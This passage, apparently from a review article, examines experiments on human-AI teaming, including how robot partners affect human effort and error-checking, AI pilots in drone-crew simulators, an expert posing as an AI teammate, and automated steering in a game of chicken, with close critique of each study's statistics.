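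A follow-up, *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023), reversed the robot's effect on pay. Another 60 people had a chance of winning equal to the sum of the two scores divided by 100, so a faster robot now helped them. The faster robot no longer discouraged people. Each extra robot point went with a rise of 0.023 in the human score, which is not distinguishable from zero but is clearly different from the fall of 0.043 in the competition. People also liked the faster robot more when it helped them. The two groups took part months apart and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to them, so other differences could have contributed.

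These experiments isolate the effect of a machine's speed on one person's effort. They don't measure coordination, because the person and the robot never had to fit their actions together. The follow-up matters most for teams. The Super Mario players shared a bonus with their AI partner, so a better partner improved their chances. This kind of discouragement therefore shouldn't have affected them.

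### Checking after a robot

Shared goals can also reduce effort, because people may leave the work to a reliable partner. Psychologists call it social loafing when someone makes less effort in a team than alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it in 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

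Some students worked alone. The others received boards with defects already marked, supposedly by a robot arm that in fact only pretended to inspect them. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but in the last 80 they left out 5 of the 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and those working after the robot found 3.3. The difference is uncertain because there were so few students, and it passes the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test.

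Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with a robot partner looked at the defects without paying full attention. A simpler possibility is that these students were out of practice or had stopped expecting to find unmarked defects. They hadn't yet seen one, while the students working alone had been finding defects unaided for 240 pictures.

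The experiment isolates the effect of checking work after a seemingly reliable robot, but it can't show whether a human partner would have had the same effect. Cymek and Manzey had earlier found that people who double-checked chemical products after an almost faultless human colleague also missed more defects than people who checked alone. But in an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled about as many gift bags with cotton balls when working with a robot as when working alone, though they tended to report less effort with the robot.

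Cymek and colleagues didn't measure coordination either. A partition separated the students from the robot, and they received its marks only after it had finished.

### Calling the AI an employee

People may also check less carefully because they feel less responsible for the result. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether what a company calls its AI affects this. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows.

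In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical, so any difference in the reviews came from the label.

Among all managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. Effects appeared among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. The table compares the AI-employee label with the AI-tool label in that group.

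| Outcome | AI tool | Effect of the AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

Managers' accuracy fell by about 16% on a score that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their corrections that were right. The human-employee label caused no similar fall, so the managers weren't relaxing just because someone else had written the draft.

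Many of the additional requests for review were sensible, even though they look like buck-passing. The researchers paid managers who requested another review after missing more than half of the errors, and penalised those who requested one after missing half or fewer. Managers in this group made the right decision more often under the AI-employee label. They had done worse reviews, and many seem to have known it. A company would still have to pay someone to check the documents again.

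In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company whose managers, when something goes wrong, ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can fire it or give it a performance review. Fortune also reports Kropp's view that people became lazier because they felt able to shift responsibility to the technology. That is plausible, but the main results cover the quality of the reviews, not how hard people worked on them.

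The subgroup is also fairly small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 people, or some 60 per label. Companies that put AI on their charts differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or use of AI. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice from BCG, the consultancy that employs three of the four researchers, says that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect was limited to this subgroup.

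### Lost effort and lost team output

People who put in less effort produce less. Their team also produces less unless the machine adds enough to make up the difference. In the colouring task, the machine was only as good as the person it replaced, so nothing offset the lower effort and the whole line produced less.

In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, a student and the robot together did better than a student alone, even though the students working with the robot missed defects that they might have caught alone. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects, or roughly 19 out of 24. In the last 80 pictures, the robot marked 19 defects and the students found 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 22 if they left the correct marks in place.

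Lower effort would have to explain a much larger loss in the Super Mario experiment than in the other tasks. In the illustration based on solo scores, process loss grew by about 2.1 ingredients in the first round with the AI. An average person collected 6.4 alone, so if lower effort were the only cause, the human partner would have had to collect about a third less. The loss was about 2% in the colouring task, 8% across the full range of robot speeds in the letter-counting competition and about a fifth in the search for unmarked defects. These tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the smaller losses make it unlikely that effort alone caused the drop in the Super Mario experiment.

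A machine can also give people a reason to work harder. Beer, Qi and Rios (2025), in *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, had two workers complete a joint project one after the other, with a bonus for finishing early. Each worker has to guess whether a human colleague will do their part, and effort is wasted if they don't. The researchers predicted that replacing one worker with a robot would remove this doubt and make the other more productive. Pairs with a robot finished more projects and took less time. Some of that gain came directly from automating half of the work, so the gain alone doesn't show that people tried harder.

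Corgnet and colleagues expect social incentives to matter more in jobs where one worker's effort affects how much another can produce. Slacking in these jobs would cost colleagues money even under a piece rate, so altruism and social pressure would apply there too. Low effort can also cause coordination failures in such jobs. A player who cares less about the score may stop watching where the partner is going, so lower effort may have caused some of the collisions in the Super Mario game.

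## AI crew members in drone and emergency-response simulators

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were testing computer teammates several years before the Super Mario experiment. Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona had studied simulated drone crews since 1997, at first with people only. The US Air Force Research Laboratory then built a computer model that could act as the pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports how 30 crews performed with and without it.

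Players of Dash and Dine could all see on one screen where everyone was heading. But each member of a drone crew has information that the others lack, so members coordinate mostly by sending the right message to the right person in time.

### A computer in the pilot's seat

The crew has 40 minutes to photograph a series of ground targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot where the next target is and what speed and altitude limits apply there. The pilot flies the drone and agrees with the photographer on an altitude and speed that suit the camera. The photographer then tells the other two whether the picture is good, so that they can move on. The crew members communicate by text chat.

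The computer pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates human memory, attention and learning. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

Cooke and colleagues compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. The navigator and photographer were always new to the task. The pilot was a computer, another newcomer, or an experimenter who followed a script of well-timed questions. The study had 70 participants, with three in each crew that had a newcomer as pilot and two in each of the others. Each crew flew five missions.

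The computer was the pilot from the first mission, so nobody lost a familiar colleague or an established routine. The disruption caused by replacing a teammate therefore can't explain a difference between the computer-pilot and novice crews. That explanation is hard to rule out in the Super Mario experiment.

### The same mission score, but slower work at each target

| Average | Computer pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
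|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target-processing efficiency (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The team score depends most on how many good photographs the crew takes per minute. The computer-pilot crews scored no worse than the novice crews, and the journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), describes the two as performing equally well. But with so few crews, the published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 20 points with the computer pilot to a gain of about 110.

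In four of the 50 missions with a computer pilot, the program stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it correctly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated these scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. This makes the computer-pilot crews look better than they were, because a pilot that stops responding is a real failure. But it doesn't change the result much. If the estimates were close to the average, replacing them with zeros still gives the computer-pilot crews a score of about 270.

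The loss is clearer in target-processing efficiency. A crew starts each target with 1,000 points and loses one for every second it spends in the target area, plus 200 for a bad or missed photograph. The computer-pilot crews scored 46 points lower than the novice crews, which is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at every target or about one more failed photograph in every four or five targets.

The AI pilot could fly, but it did much worse with human teammates. In 120 test runs with simple software in the other two seats, its own score was 889, well above the novice human pilots' 765. With people in those seats, it scored 608. Its results also varied about three times as much as the novices', which suggests that it did well in some missions and very badly in others.

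The computer-pilot crews showed no sign of catching up in 200 minutes of flying together, whereas the Super Mario teams closed their gap within six minutes. The computer-pilot crews' team score fell between the first mission and the last, but the last mission was also the hardest, with 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. The differences in trend between the three kinds of crew could also be due to chance.

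### Sending information before anyone asks

Researchers who study these crews distinguish between pushing and pulling information. A navigator pushes information by writing "the next target has a height limit of 3,000 feet" while the drone is still on its way, and a pilot pulls it by arriving and asking "is there a height limit here?" To push information, the sender has to anticipate what a teammate will need and when.

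In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, messages waited an average of 10.5 seconds before the recipient opened them. Pulling information, by asking a question and waiting for the answer, would therefore take about 21 seconds, not counting typing. If the drone is already over the target, the crew loses about 21 points of efficiency during that wait, nearly half the gap between the computer-pilot and novice crews. The crew avoids this loss if the information arrives before the drone reaches the target.

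As the human novice crews gained experience, their questions about what others were doing fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth. In the crews with a computer pilot, the number barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that these crews never matured, but the crews also had less room to improve because they asked few questions from the start.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, attribute the problem to the model's very limited information about the navigator's and photographer's tasks. The model had information about its own task and could request what it needed, but it didn't send the other two what they needed in time. They also argue that one member's habits spread to the rest of the crew. The results from the experimenter crews support this, because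 the experimenter asked questions at the right moments and these crews went on to exchange the most status updates.

It is less certain that the computer made its human teammates volunteer less information. If the three members of a novice crew each sent a third of the 19.3 updates, a computer pilot that sent none would cut the total to about 13 even if the other two sent as many as before. The actual total was higher, at 14.9. The drop in questions is too large to explain in this way, so the people probably did ask fewer questions.

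They may have done so because of their instructions. The model processed free-form English poorly, so the navigator and photographer received sample messages to imitate, which used full sentences and put everything about a target in one message. The samples contain statements and commands but no questions to the pilot. Communication in the novice crews developed naturally, so some of the difference between the crews may come from the writing rules rather than from the partner.

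Demir and colleagues say that crews with a computer pilot asked for information ("pulled") more than they offered it unprompted ("pushed"). Human-only crews did more of both, so they shared more information overall.

A further experiment suggests that people can learn to push information to a limited partner. Twenty crews flew ten missions with a trained experimenter who secretly imitated the computer pilot, including its small vocabulary (a Wizard-of-Oz design). Over the missions, the crews pushed more information, pulled less and performed better. They had twice as many missions as the earlier crews, a sheet of advice on how to write to the pilot, and a pilot that failed only when the experimenters intended. The experiment had no human-only group, so it can't show whether these crews caught up with human-only crews.

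### Rigid and flexible crews

The researchers also looked at the rhythm of the messages. For every minute of a mission, they noted which of the three members had written something. A computer then compared every minute with every other minute and looked for matches. A single match means little, since the same two people may happen to write in minutes 5 and 20. If minutes 6 and 21 also match, and then 7 and 22, the crew is repeating a sequence. The share of matches that belong to such runs is called determinism:

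DET = Σ(l ≥ l_min) l·P(l) / Σ(l ≥ 1) l·P(l)

Here *l* is the length of a run, P(*l*) is how common runs of that length are, and l_min is the shortest run that counts. Suppose a mission has 20 isolated matches, plus ten runs of two minutes and ten runs of four minutes. If l_min is two minutes, determinism is (20 + 40) / (20 + 20 + 40), or 75%. Scores range from 0% for a crew that never repeats a sequence to 100% for one that repeats itself perfectly.

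Demir and colleagues describe one example crew with the computer pilot as rigid (52% determinism), one with the experimenter as metastable (47%) and one with the novice as unstable (34%). Two people cooking together would be rigid if they kept to the same order of steps while a pan burned, and unstable if they had no order at all. They would be metastable if they had a usual order but could drop it to save the pan and then return to it.

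The experimenter crews did best, and *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) concludes that crews perform best between the two extremes. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The experimenter crews, which fell between the extremes, were also the ones with an expert pilot, who could have raised their scores regardless of the rhythm of their messages.

"Rigid" may also be a misleading description of the computer-pilot crews. High determinism in these crews tended to come from periods when all three members were silent. One long silence matches another perfectly, so a crew that has stopped communicating looks highly organised by this measure.

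Rigidity should matter most when something unexpected happens. The experimenters introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission. In the 2016 report, the experimenter crews clearly did best, with odds of overcoming a roadblock about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the computer-pilot crews. The computer-pilot crews also overcame fewer roadblocks than the novices, but that difference isn't statistically significant. A later paper, *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, cites this research as showing that rigid communication made crews worse at overcoming roadblocks.

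### Emergency dispatch with an AI that can't talk

The AI drone pilot flew worse than the people it replaced, at least when it worked with people. By contrast, the AI in *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) was far better than its human teammates. The experiment used NeoCITIES, a simulator in which three players send a city's police, fire and hazardous-materials units to emergencies. For example, a tanker collision needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Some events need their units in a particular order.

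McNeese and colleagues recruited 60 people online and varied how many of the three seats an AI held, from none to all three, with ten teams of each kind. The AI had learned by trial and error over 200,000 simulated rounds, rewarded for moving units closer to suitable events. It could play any role but couldn't use the chat. The human players read instructions, watched short videos and played five rounds of five minutes each.

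The team score depends on speed:

Score = 100 × (W − R) / (W − B + 1)

R is the team's penalty for slow or missed responses, W is the penalty it would get if it completed no events, and B is the penalty it would get if it completed every event immediately. If W is 40 and B is 0, a team with a penalty of 10 scores about 73.

Mixed teams scored about twice as high as human-only teams, and AI-only teams scored highest. Whether a mixed team had one AI or two made no detectable difference.

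A rough benchmark compares the mixed teams' scores with what their members' abilities predict. If the human-only teams' score is set to 100, the mixed teams scored about 200, which was 17% less than the AI-only teams' score of about 240. Dividing by three gives about 33 points per person and 80 per AI. If these points simply add up, a team with one AI should score about 147 and a team with two about 193. Both scored about 200, so there is no sign of process loss. The calculation is only a guide, because units that have to arrive together don't produce separate scores that can be added. It is also unclear why the second AI added nothing.

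The mixed teams also did better on situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. McNeese and colleagues calculated it from whether units arrived in the right order and close together in time, rather than by asking players what they knew. Much the same behaviour produces a good score, so the result is better evidence of fast, correct dispatching than of people understanding the situation.

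By contrast, teams with AI members reported less shared understanding. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, human-only teams rated theirs at 74.8, teams with one AI at 43.8 and teams with two at 43.0. (The abstract gives the difference as 58%, but the mixed teams' rating was about 42% lower, or 58% of the human-only rating.) The questionnaire covers how people perceive their team, including whether teammates are good listeners, and a teammate that can't chat will be rated poorly on that.

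A statistical model in the same paper links higher ratings for team interaction to lower scores. The model pools all the teams with human members, and the human-only teams had both the highest ratings and the lowest scores, so the link doesn't mean that understanding one another is harmful.

In both simulators, overall performance did not fall, but part of the teamwork got worse. The drone crews kept their mission score but worked less efficiently at each target and exchanged fewer updates. The NeoCITIES teams doubled their score, but their members felt they understood one another less. The AI's skill explains much of that result, but the screen probably helped too, because it showed every player which units an event still needed and let them open a map of where everything was. The AI therefore didn't have to tell anyone what it was doing, whereas the drone pilot's teammates depended on its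 messages.

### What a fluent AI would change

In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give large language models as an example of the technology behind newer AI agents. These models learn from huge amounts of text and easily handle typing errors and abbreviations. The instructions for the AI drone pilot, by contrast, warned that it would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint "H-area", and that an ambiguous message could make it malfunction.

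The findings of repeated requests, few questions and long silences depend most on these limits. A current model would need no sample messages and would rarely stop responding because of odd wording. The low ratings of shared understanding in NeoCITIES may also be a poor guide to current AI, since people might feel differently about a teammate that explained where it was sending its trucks.

The failure to anticipate depends less on language. A chatbot that writes perfect English but speaks only when asked would still leave the photographer waiting. To prevent that, it would have to keep track of what each teammate knows and needs, and decide when to interrupt.

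Cooke's group also ran an experiment that avoided the problem of language ability by using a human pilot in every crew. The 20 crews had three people each, and half of the navigators and photographers were told that their pilot was a computer. Mission scores were almost identical, at 256 with the supposed computer and 259 with the acknowledged human. But according to Demir and colleagues, crews told their pilot was a computer planned less and worked less efficiently at the targets. They also liked their pilot more. The deception may not have worked, since 90% of those told about a computer later said they had suspected a human, though the question may have put the idea in their heads. If the result holds, a fluent AI could still make a crew less efficient simply because its teammates know it is an AI.

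## A skilled human presented as an AI

The computer pilot in the drone crews sometimes stopped responding, and the computer player in the Super Mario experiment couldn't talk, so a more capable AI might not have harmed team performance. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) tested this possibility in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* by having a skilled person pose as an AI called Alice. Teams with Alice still did worse than teams of three participants.

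### Three pilots and one spacecraft

The task was inspired by Apollo 13, whose three astronauts had to steer a damaged spacecraft back to Earth. Three players in separate soundproofed rooms fly one virtual craft through a series of 15 rings. One moves it left and right, another moves it up and down, and the third controls its speed. Each looks out through a different window, so nobody has the full view. Random turbulence shakes the craft about five times a second.

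A run ends when the craft hits or misses a ring, or when time runs out. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the limit as 55 seconds in *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance*, a companion paper on human-only teams. At its default speed the craft needs at least 60 seconds, so the speed pilot has to go faster while leaving the other two enough time to steer.

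The first five rings have 2.5 times the radius of the craft, the next five have twice its radius, and the last five have 1.5 times its radius. The craft can therefore be off-centre by 1.5 times its radius in the easiest rings, but by only half its radius in the hardest.

Each team flew 45 runs in each of three sessions, held at least a day apart. The highest possible score was 2,025 rings. The rules on talking changed every five runs. Depending on the rule, the pilots had to stay silent, could use only command words such as "left" or "faster", or could talk freely.

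Ten teams had three participants. The other twelve had two participants and Alice, who always controlled the speed. An instructional video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk and cooperate in real time. In fact, the same experimenter, an expert at the task, played Alice every time and spoke through a voice changer.

In this Wizard-of-Oz design, any drop in team performance must come from the belief that Alice is an AI, the way the experimenter played the part, or some other difference between the two groups. A program's slow reactions or poor grasp of language can't be the cause, because a human played Alice.

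### Fewer rings with Alice

The table compares the two kinds of team. F increases with the size of the gap between them relative to the variation among teams of the same kind. P is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Rings passed | F(1,20) | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 23.3 | 0.0001 | Fewer with Alice |
| Easy rings | 0.6 | 0.44 | No clear difference |
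| Intermediate rings | 5.7 | 0.03 | Fewer with Alice |
| Hard rings | 4.4 | 0.049 | Fewer with Alice |
| Session 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 | No clear difference |
| Session 2 | 11.3 | 0.003 | Fewer with Alice |
| Session 3 | 14.3 | 0.001 | Fewer with Alice |
| No talking | 13.3 | 0.002 | Fewer with Alice |
| Command words only | 12.1 | 0.002 | Fewer with Alice |
| Free speech | 13.9 | 0.001 | Fewer with Alice |

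With this many teams, an F of 23.3 corresponds to an overall gap of about two standard deviations, so an average team with Alice would rank near the bottom of the human-only teams.

Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm as the task gets harder. But a team that fails early never reaches the later rings, so even a constant disadvantage at each ring would produce a gap that grows over the later rings. Suppose one team has a 95% chance of passing each ring it reaches and another has a 90% chance. On average, the second team passes 0.6 fewer of the first five rings, 1.1 fewer of the next five and 1.3 fewer of the last five, even though its chance of passing a ring is the same for small rings as for large ones.

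The figures by difficulty are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. Teams that pass more easy rings should reach more hard ones, and when the parts of a total rise and fall together like this, the F for the total can't exceed the sum of the Fs for the parts. Here that sum is only 10.7. The researchers may have counted rings differently in the two analyses, or some figures may be wrong. At least one is wrong, because the paper pairs an F of 49.8 for steering on intermediate rings with a P of 0.52, which is impossible. Even an F of 10.7 would mean a clear loss.

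Participants behaved differently with Alice too. Both steering pilots pressed their controls more often (F = 44.3 for left–right and 36.4 for up–down), although Alice pressed about as often as the human speed pilots. Teams with Alice also spoke less often and for less time. This probably didn't cause their lower performance, because the performance gap was just as clear when teams weren't allowed to talk.

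The steering pilots' pupils were also wider with Alice, a common sign of arousal. In human-only teams, pupils widened as the craft approached a ring, narrowed just before it and widened again afterwards. With Alice, they stayed wide and changed less. Participants with Alice also blinked more, mainly those who steered left and right. Qin and colleagues suggest that they were either less engaged or under more mental strain, but blinking can't show which.

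The brain recordings add little. The researchers measured how closely the two steering pilots' brain activity matched in four frequency bands and found a significant overall difference only in the theta band, where pairs with Alice matched more closely (P = 0.026). If the four tests were independent and there were no real effect, at least one result this strong would still occur about 10% of the time. The paper also associates Alice with weaker matching in the alpha and beta bands, but neither overall difference was significant.

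### How overcorrection works

Qin and colleagues suspect that the extra steering made the craft harder to control. Pilots have long known this problem. *Neural mechanisms underlying catastrophic failure in human-machine interaction during aerial navigation* (Saproo, Shih and colleagues, 2016) describes "pilot-induced oscillations", in which a pilot's own corrections make an aircraft swing more and more widely.

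The cause is a delay between seeing an error and correcting it. Suppose a craft is 4 metres too far to the right, and the pilot always reacts to where it was one moment earlier. The table shows the craft's position in this invented example, with negative numbers meaning too far to the left.

| Size of each correction | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the error | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
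| All of the error | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| One and a half times the error | 4 | −2 | −8 | −5 | 7 | 14.5 |

The pilot in the second row is on course after one moment, but is still reacting to the old error, so pushes the craft 4 metres too far and keeps swinging from side to side. The third pilot reacts more strongly, so each mistake leads to a larger one. The cautious pilot looks slow at first but is soon close to the right course.

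According to Faller, Cummings and colleagues (2019), pilots under high arousal can overcompensate for small errors and quickly lose control. Saproo and colleagues analysed nine people who each flew a virtual plane through a series of boxes. The plane responded 0.2 or 0.3 seconds late. As the boxes got smaller, the pilots moved the joystick more often and more forcefully, their pupils widened, and they failed sooner. The extra steering may not have caused the earlier failures, since smaller boxes are easier to miss anyway.

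The spacecraft's two steering pilots control different directions, so they can't both correct the same error, but they can still interfere with each other. If one pilot tips the craft down, the ring also moves in the other pilot's off-centre window, and the other pilot may correct a sideways error that isn't there. A person flying alone would know the downward push was coming. Knoblich and Jordan, in *Action Coordination in Groups and Individuals*, compared people who did a tracking task alone with people who shared it. Those who shared it had more trouble when they had to plan ahead.

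Both pilots also have to be on course at the same time. If each is independently on course for 90% of the rings, the craft passes through 81% of them. If overcorrection lowers each pilot's figure to 80%, the craft passes through only 64%. Turbulence increases the temptation to overcorrect. People need about a fifth of a second to react, so a pilot who tries to correct for every jolt will often be correcting for the previous one.

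### Did extra steering cause the loss?

If participants with Alice were overcorrecting, we would expect wide pupils, many presses and missed rings. But pilots who are off course have to steer more, so the presses could be a result of poor flying instead of its cause. Qin and colleagues also counted a long press and a quick tap as one action each, so a pilot with more presses might not have moved the craft more.

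The difference in presses was about as clear on easy rings, where the teams' scores were similar, as on intermediate ones, but much weaker on hard rings. This pattern may not count against overcorrection, because large rings leave room for swings. A craft that swings to either side by 0.8 of its radius will pass through every easy and intermediate ring and can still hit a hard one.

Alice's speed might also explain the extra steering. The researchers counted presses in the four seconds around each ring. If the expert flew faster than the human speed pilots, the others would have had to make more corrections in those four seconds. The paper compares how often the speed pilots pressed their controls, but not how fast the craft flew.

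Participants might also have overcorrected because they couldn't tell what Alice would do next. In the companion paper, Qin and colleagues trained a model to predict one pilot's next half-second of steering or speed control from the craft's path and the other two pilots' actions and physical responses. Teams whose members were easier to predict passed more rings. Qin and Sajda, in *Teaming with AI*, recommend making AI teammates predictable. The recommendation seems reasonable, but the result comes from ten human-only teams, whose predictability didn't rise significantly over the three sessions. The expert had also trained to play Alice consistently, so Alice may have been easier to predict than a beginner.

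The best test would be to look at the craft's path. If the craft swung wider and wider before teams with Alice missed a ring, overcorrection would be a convincing explanation.

### Trust rose but the gap remained

After the first session, participants rated Alice as less helpful and less of a leader than human speed pilots. By the third, the ratings were about the same, and trust in Alice had risen after every session. But the teams' scores didn't catch up. The gap in scores was clear only from the second session on, and may have grown.

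In the Super Mario experiment, by contrast, people became more suspicious of AI, yet their teams caught up. A company that introduces an AI teammate therefore can't use a trust survey to tell whether the team is working well.

Trust in Alice may have been justified, since an expert was at the controls, but trusting a teammate doesn't necessarily make people calmer.

Participants may also have begun to suspect that Alice was human. Qin and colleagues disguised the voice but do not report checking whether participants believed Alice was an AI. If some stopped believing it, their trust could have risen for that reason, and the continuing gap would be harder to attribute to that belief.

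The helpfulness ratings might have converged partly because people became less impressed with their human teammates. In the companion paper, members of human-only teams rated one another less helpful from session to session, even as their scores improved. Teams that gave higher ratings also tended to pass fewer rings. People may notice help most when they are struggling.

### What else differed between the teams

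Qin and colleagues ran the human-only teams first and the teams with Alice afterwards. They didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so differences in recruitment, equipment or instructions could have affected the scores.

They also excluded 13 of the 23 three-person teams, but only one of the 13 two-person teams. Five of the three-person teams didn't complete all the sessions, and eight had problems with computers or brain recordings. The technical problems probably had little to do with skill. But people who keep failing may be less willing to come back, which would leave the stronger teams in the comparison.

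Excluding teams wouldn't explain the whole gap, even in the worst case. If the researchers had happened to exclude the 13 weakest teams, and scores followed a normal distribution, the remaining ten would have been ahead by about one standard deviation, but the actual gap was about two.

The researchers could have kept more teams for the main comparison, because a team with a bad brain recording still has a score. The companion paper gives scores for 17 human-only teams, which are probably among the 18 three-person teams that completed all the sessions in the Alice study, since both papers describe the same task in the same laboratory. Comparing all 17 with the teams that had Alice would have made the result more reliable.

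The two groups also differed in their experience of the controls. The human-only teams drew new roles for every session, so by the second session some members had done a teammate's job and seen the craft through that teammate's window. Participants with Alice never controlled the speed. This could explain why the gap became clear only in the second session, although participants with Alice also had more practice at steering, which should have helped them.

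The expert used a large monitor and a keyboard, while the human speed pilots wore headsets and used a trackpad. Either set-up could have been better for judging distance or controlling speed. The expert was probably skilled, but the researchers had no solo scores to compare because the task needs three people.

A better experiment would give every team the same expert on the same equipment and tell only half the teams that the expert was an AI. Cooke's group did something close to this with drone crews, and mission scores hardly differed.

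### A machine as good as a person

By contrast, *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (Bennett, Hedley and colleagues, 2023) used a real machine. In this University of Newcastle study, two players in a Pong game moved paddles left and right to bounce falling balls. The researchers compared 63 pairs of people with 288 pairs made up of one person and one program. They designed the programs to miss about as many balls as people did, from 5% when there were the fewest balls to 65% when there were the most.

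Partners couldn't talk. In some rounds, each player had separate balls. In others, they shared all the balls and either worked for a joint score or competed.

Across all rounds, people paired with another human had a miss rate about five percentage points lower than people paired with a program, though there was no clear difference in rounds with the fewest balls. Human pairs' miss rate was 5.3 percentage points lower when they worked together than when they competed. For people paired with a program, it was only 0.6 points lower.

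Bennett and colleagues measured process loss by comparing each pair's result with its members' solo results:

C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares of balls that the two players miss when they play separately, and p(AB) is the share they miss as a pair. If each misses 40% alone and they don't affect each other, both should miss the same ball 16% of the time. A pair that misses 25% therefore scores 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. The benchmark is demanding because it assumes that both players can try for every ball. Human pairs and human–machine pairs both fell short of it on average, but human–machine pairs fell short by 0.055 more.

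Comparing each pair with its own members' solo results also removes much of the problem caused by an age difference between the groups. The researchers tested human pairs first so they could match the programs to them, and the people who later played with a program were seven years older on average. Older players may be slower at an arcade game.

Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*, used the paddles' positions to find out where the loss came from. When human pairs worked together instead of competing, the average distance between their paddles grew by 12% of the screen's width, compared with only 3% for human–machine pairs. Human–machine pairs also tended to move in step more. Pairs that stayed close together had more process loss, probably because they were duplicating work.

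Most of the programs followed the balls and ignored the person they were paired with, so the person had to do all the adjusting. One program avoided the person's position when the two were supposed to work together, but its teams did no better. Keeping out of the way may not be enough if the person doesn't notice or can't tell which part of the screen the program will cover.

The researchers told some participants that their partner was a machine and others only that they would play with another player, but this made no difference to performance. In Pong, the program's behaviour seems to have mattered more than what people believed about it. That makes belief a less convincing explanation for the loss with Alice, though belief could matter more in the spacecraft, where a single nervous correction can end the run for all three pilots.

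## Steering assistance and the loss of turn-taking between drivers

AI can also change how people coordinate when everyone still has a human partner. Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues ran two experiments in which pairs of people drove small cars towards each other, and some of the cars could brake or steer by themselves. The AI assistance simply acted whenever the car came within a fixed distance of an obstacle.

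Drivers with automatic steering never took turns at giving way, but they also crashed less and earned more than drivers without it. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI can stop people from cooperating, but not that it lowers performance.

### The game of chicken

Two cars meet on a road wide enough for one. If one driver pulls off, the other gets through quickly. If neither does, they crash. Game theorists call this the game of chicken. In the earnings table below, *b* is the value of an unobstructed drive and *c*, which is smaller than *b*, is the cost of giving way.

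| Your choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | *b* |
| Give way | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Each driver should give way if the other goes straight, and go straight if the other gives way, but neither knows what the other will do.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. If both drivers give way, they earn 6 each and nobody uses the road. If only one gives way, they earn 16 in total, the best joint result. Drivers who meet repeatedly can take turns, each earning 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8.

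Two drivers who take turns giving way would earn just as much in total if the same driver gave way every time, but that driver would have little reason to accept this. In *Children Coordinate in a Recurrent Social Dilemma by Taking Turns*, Grueneisen and Tomasello had 20 pairs of five-year-olds steer toy trains towards each other to win stickers. Twelve pairs took turns. Pairs that took turns more often argued less and shared the stickers more equally, but won only slightly more in total. In one of the other pairs, the dominant child went straight in all 12 rounds.

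### Four kinds of car

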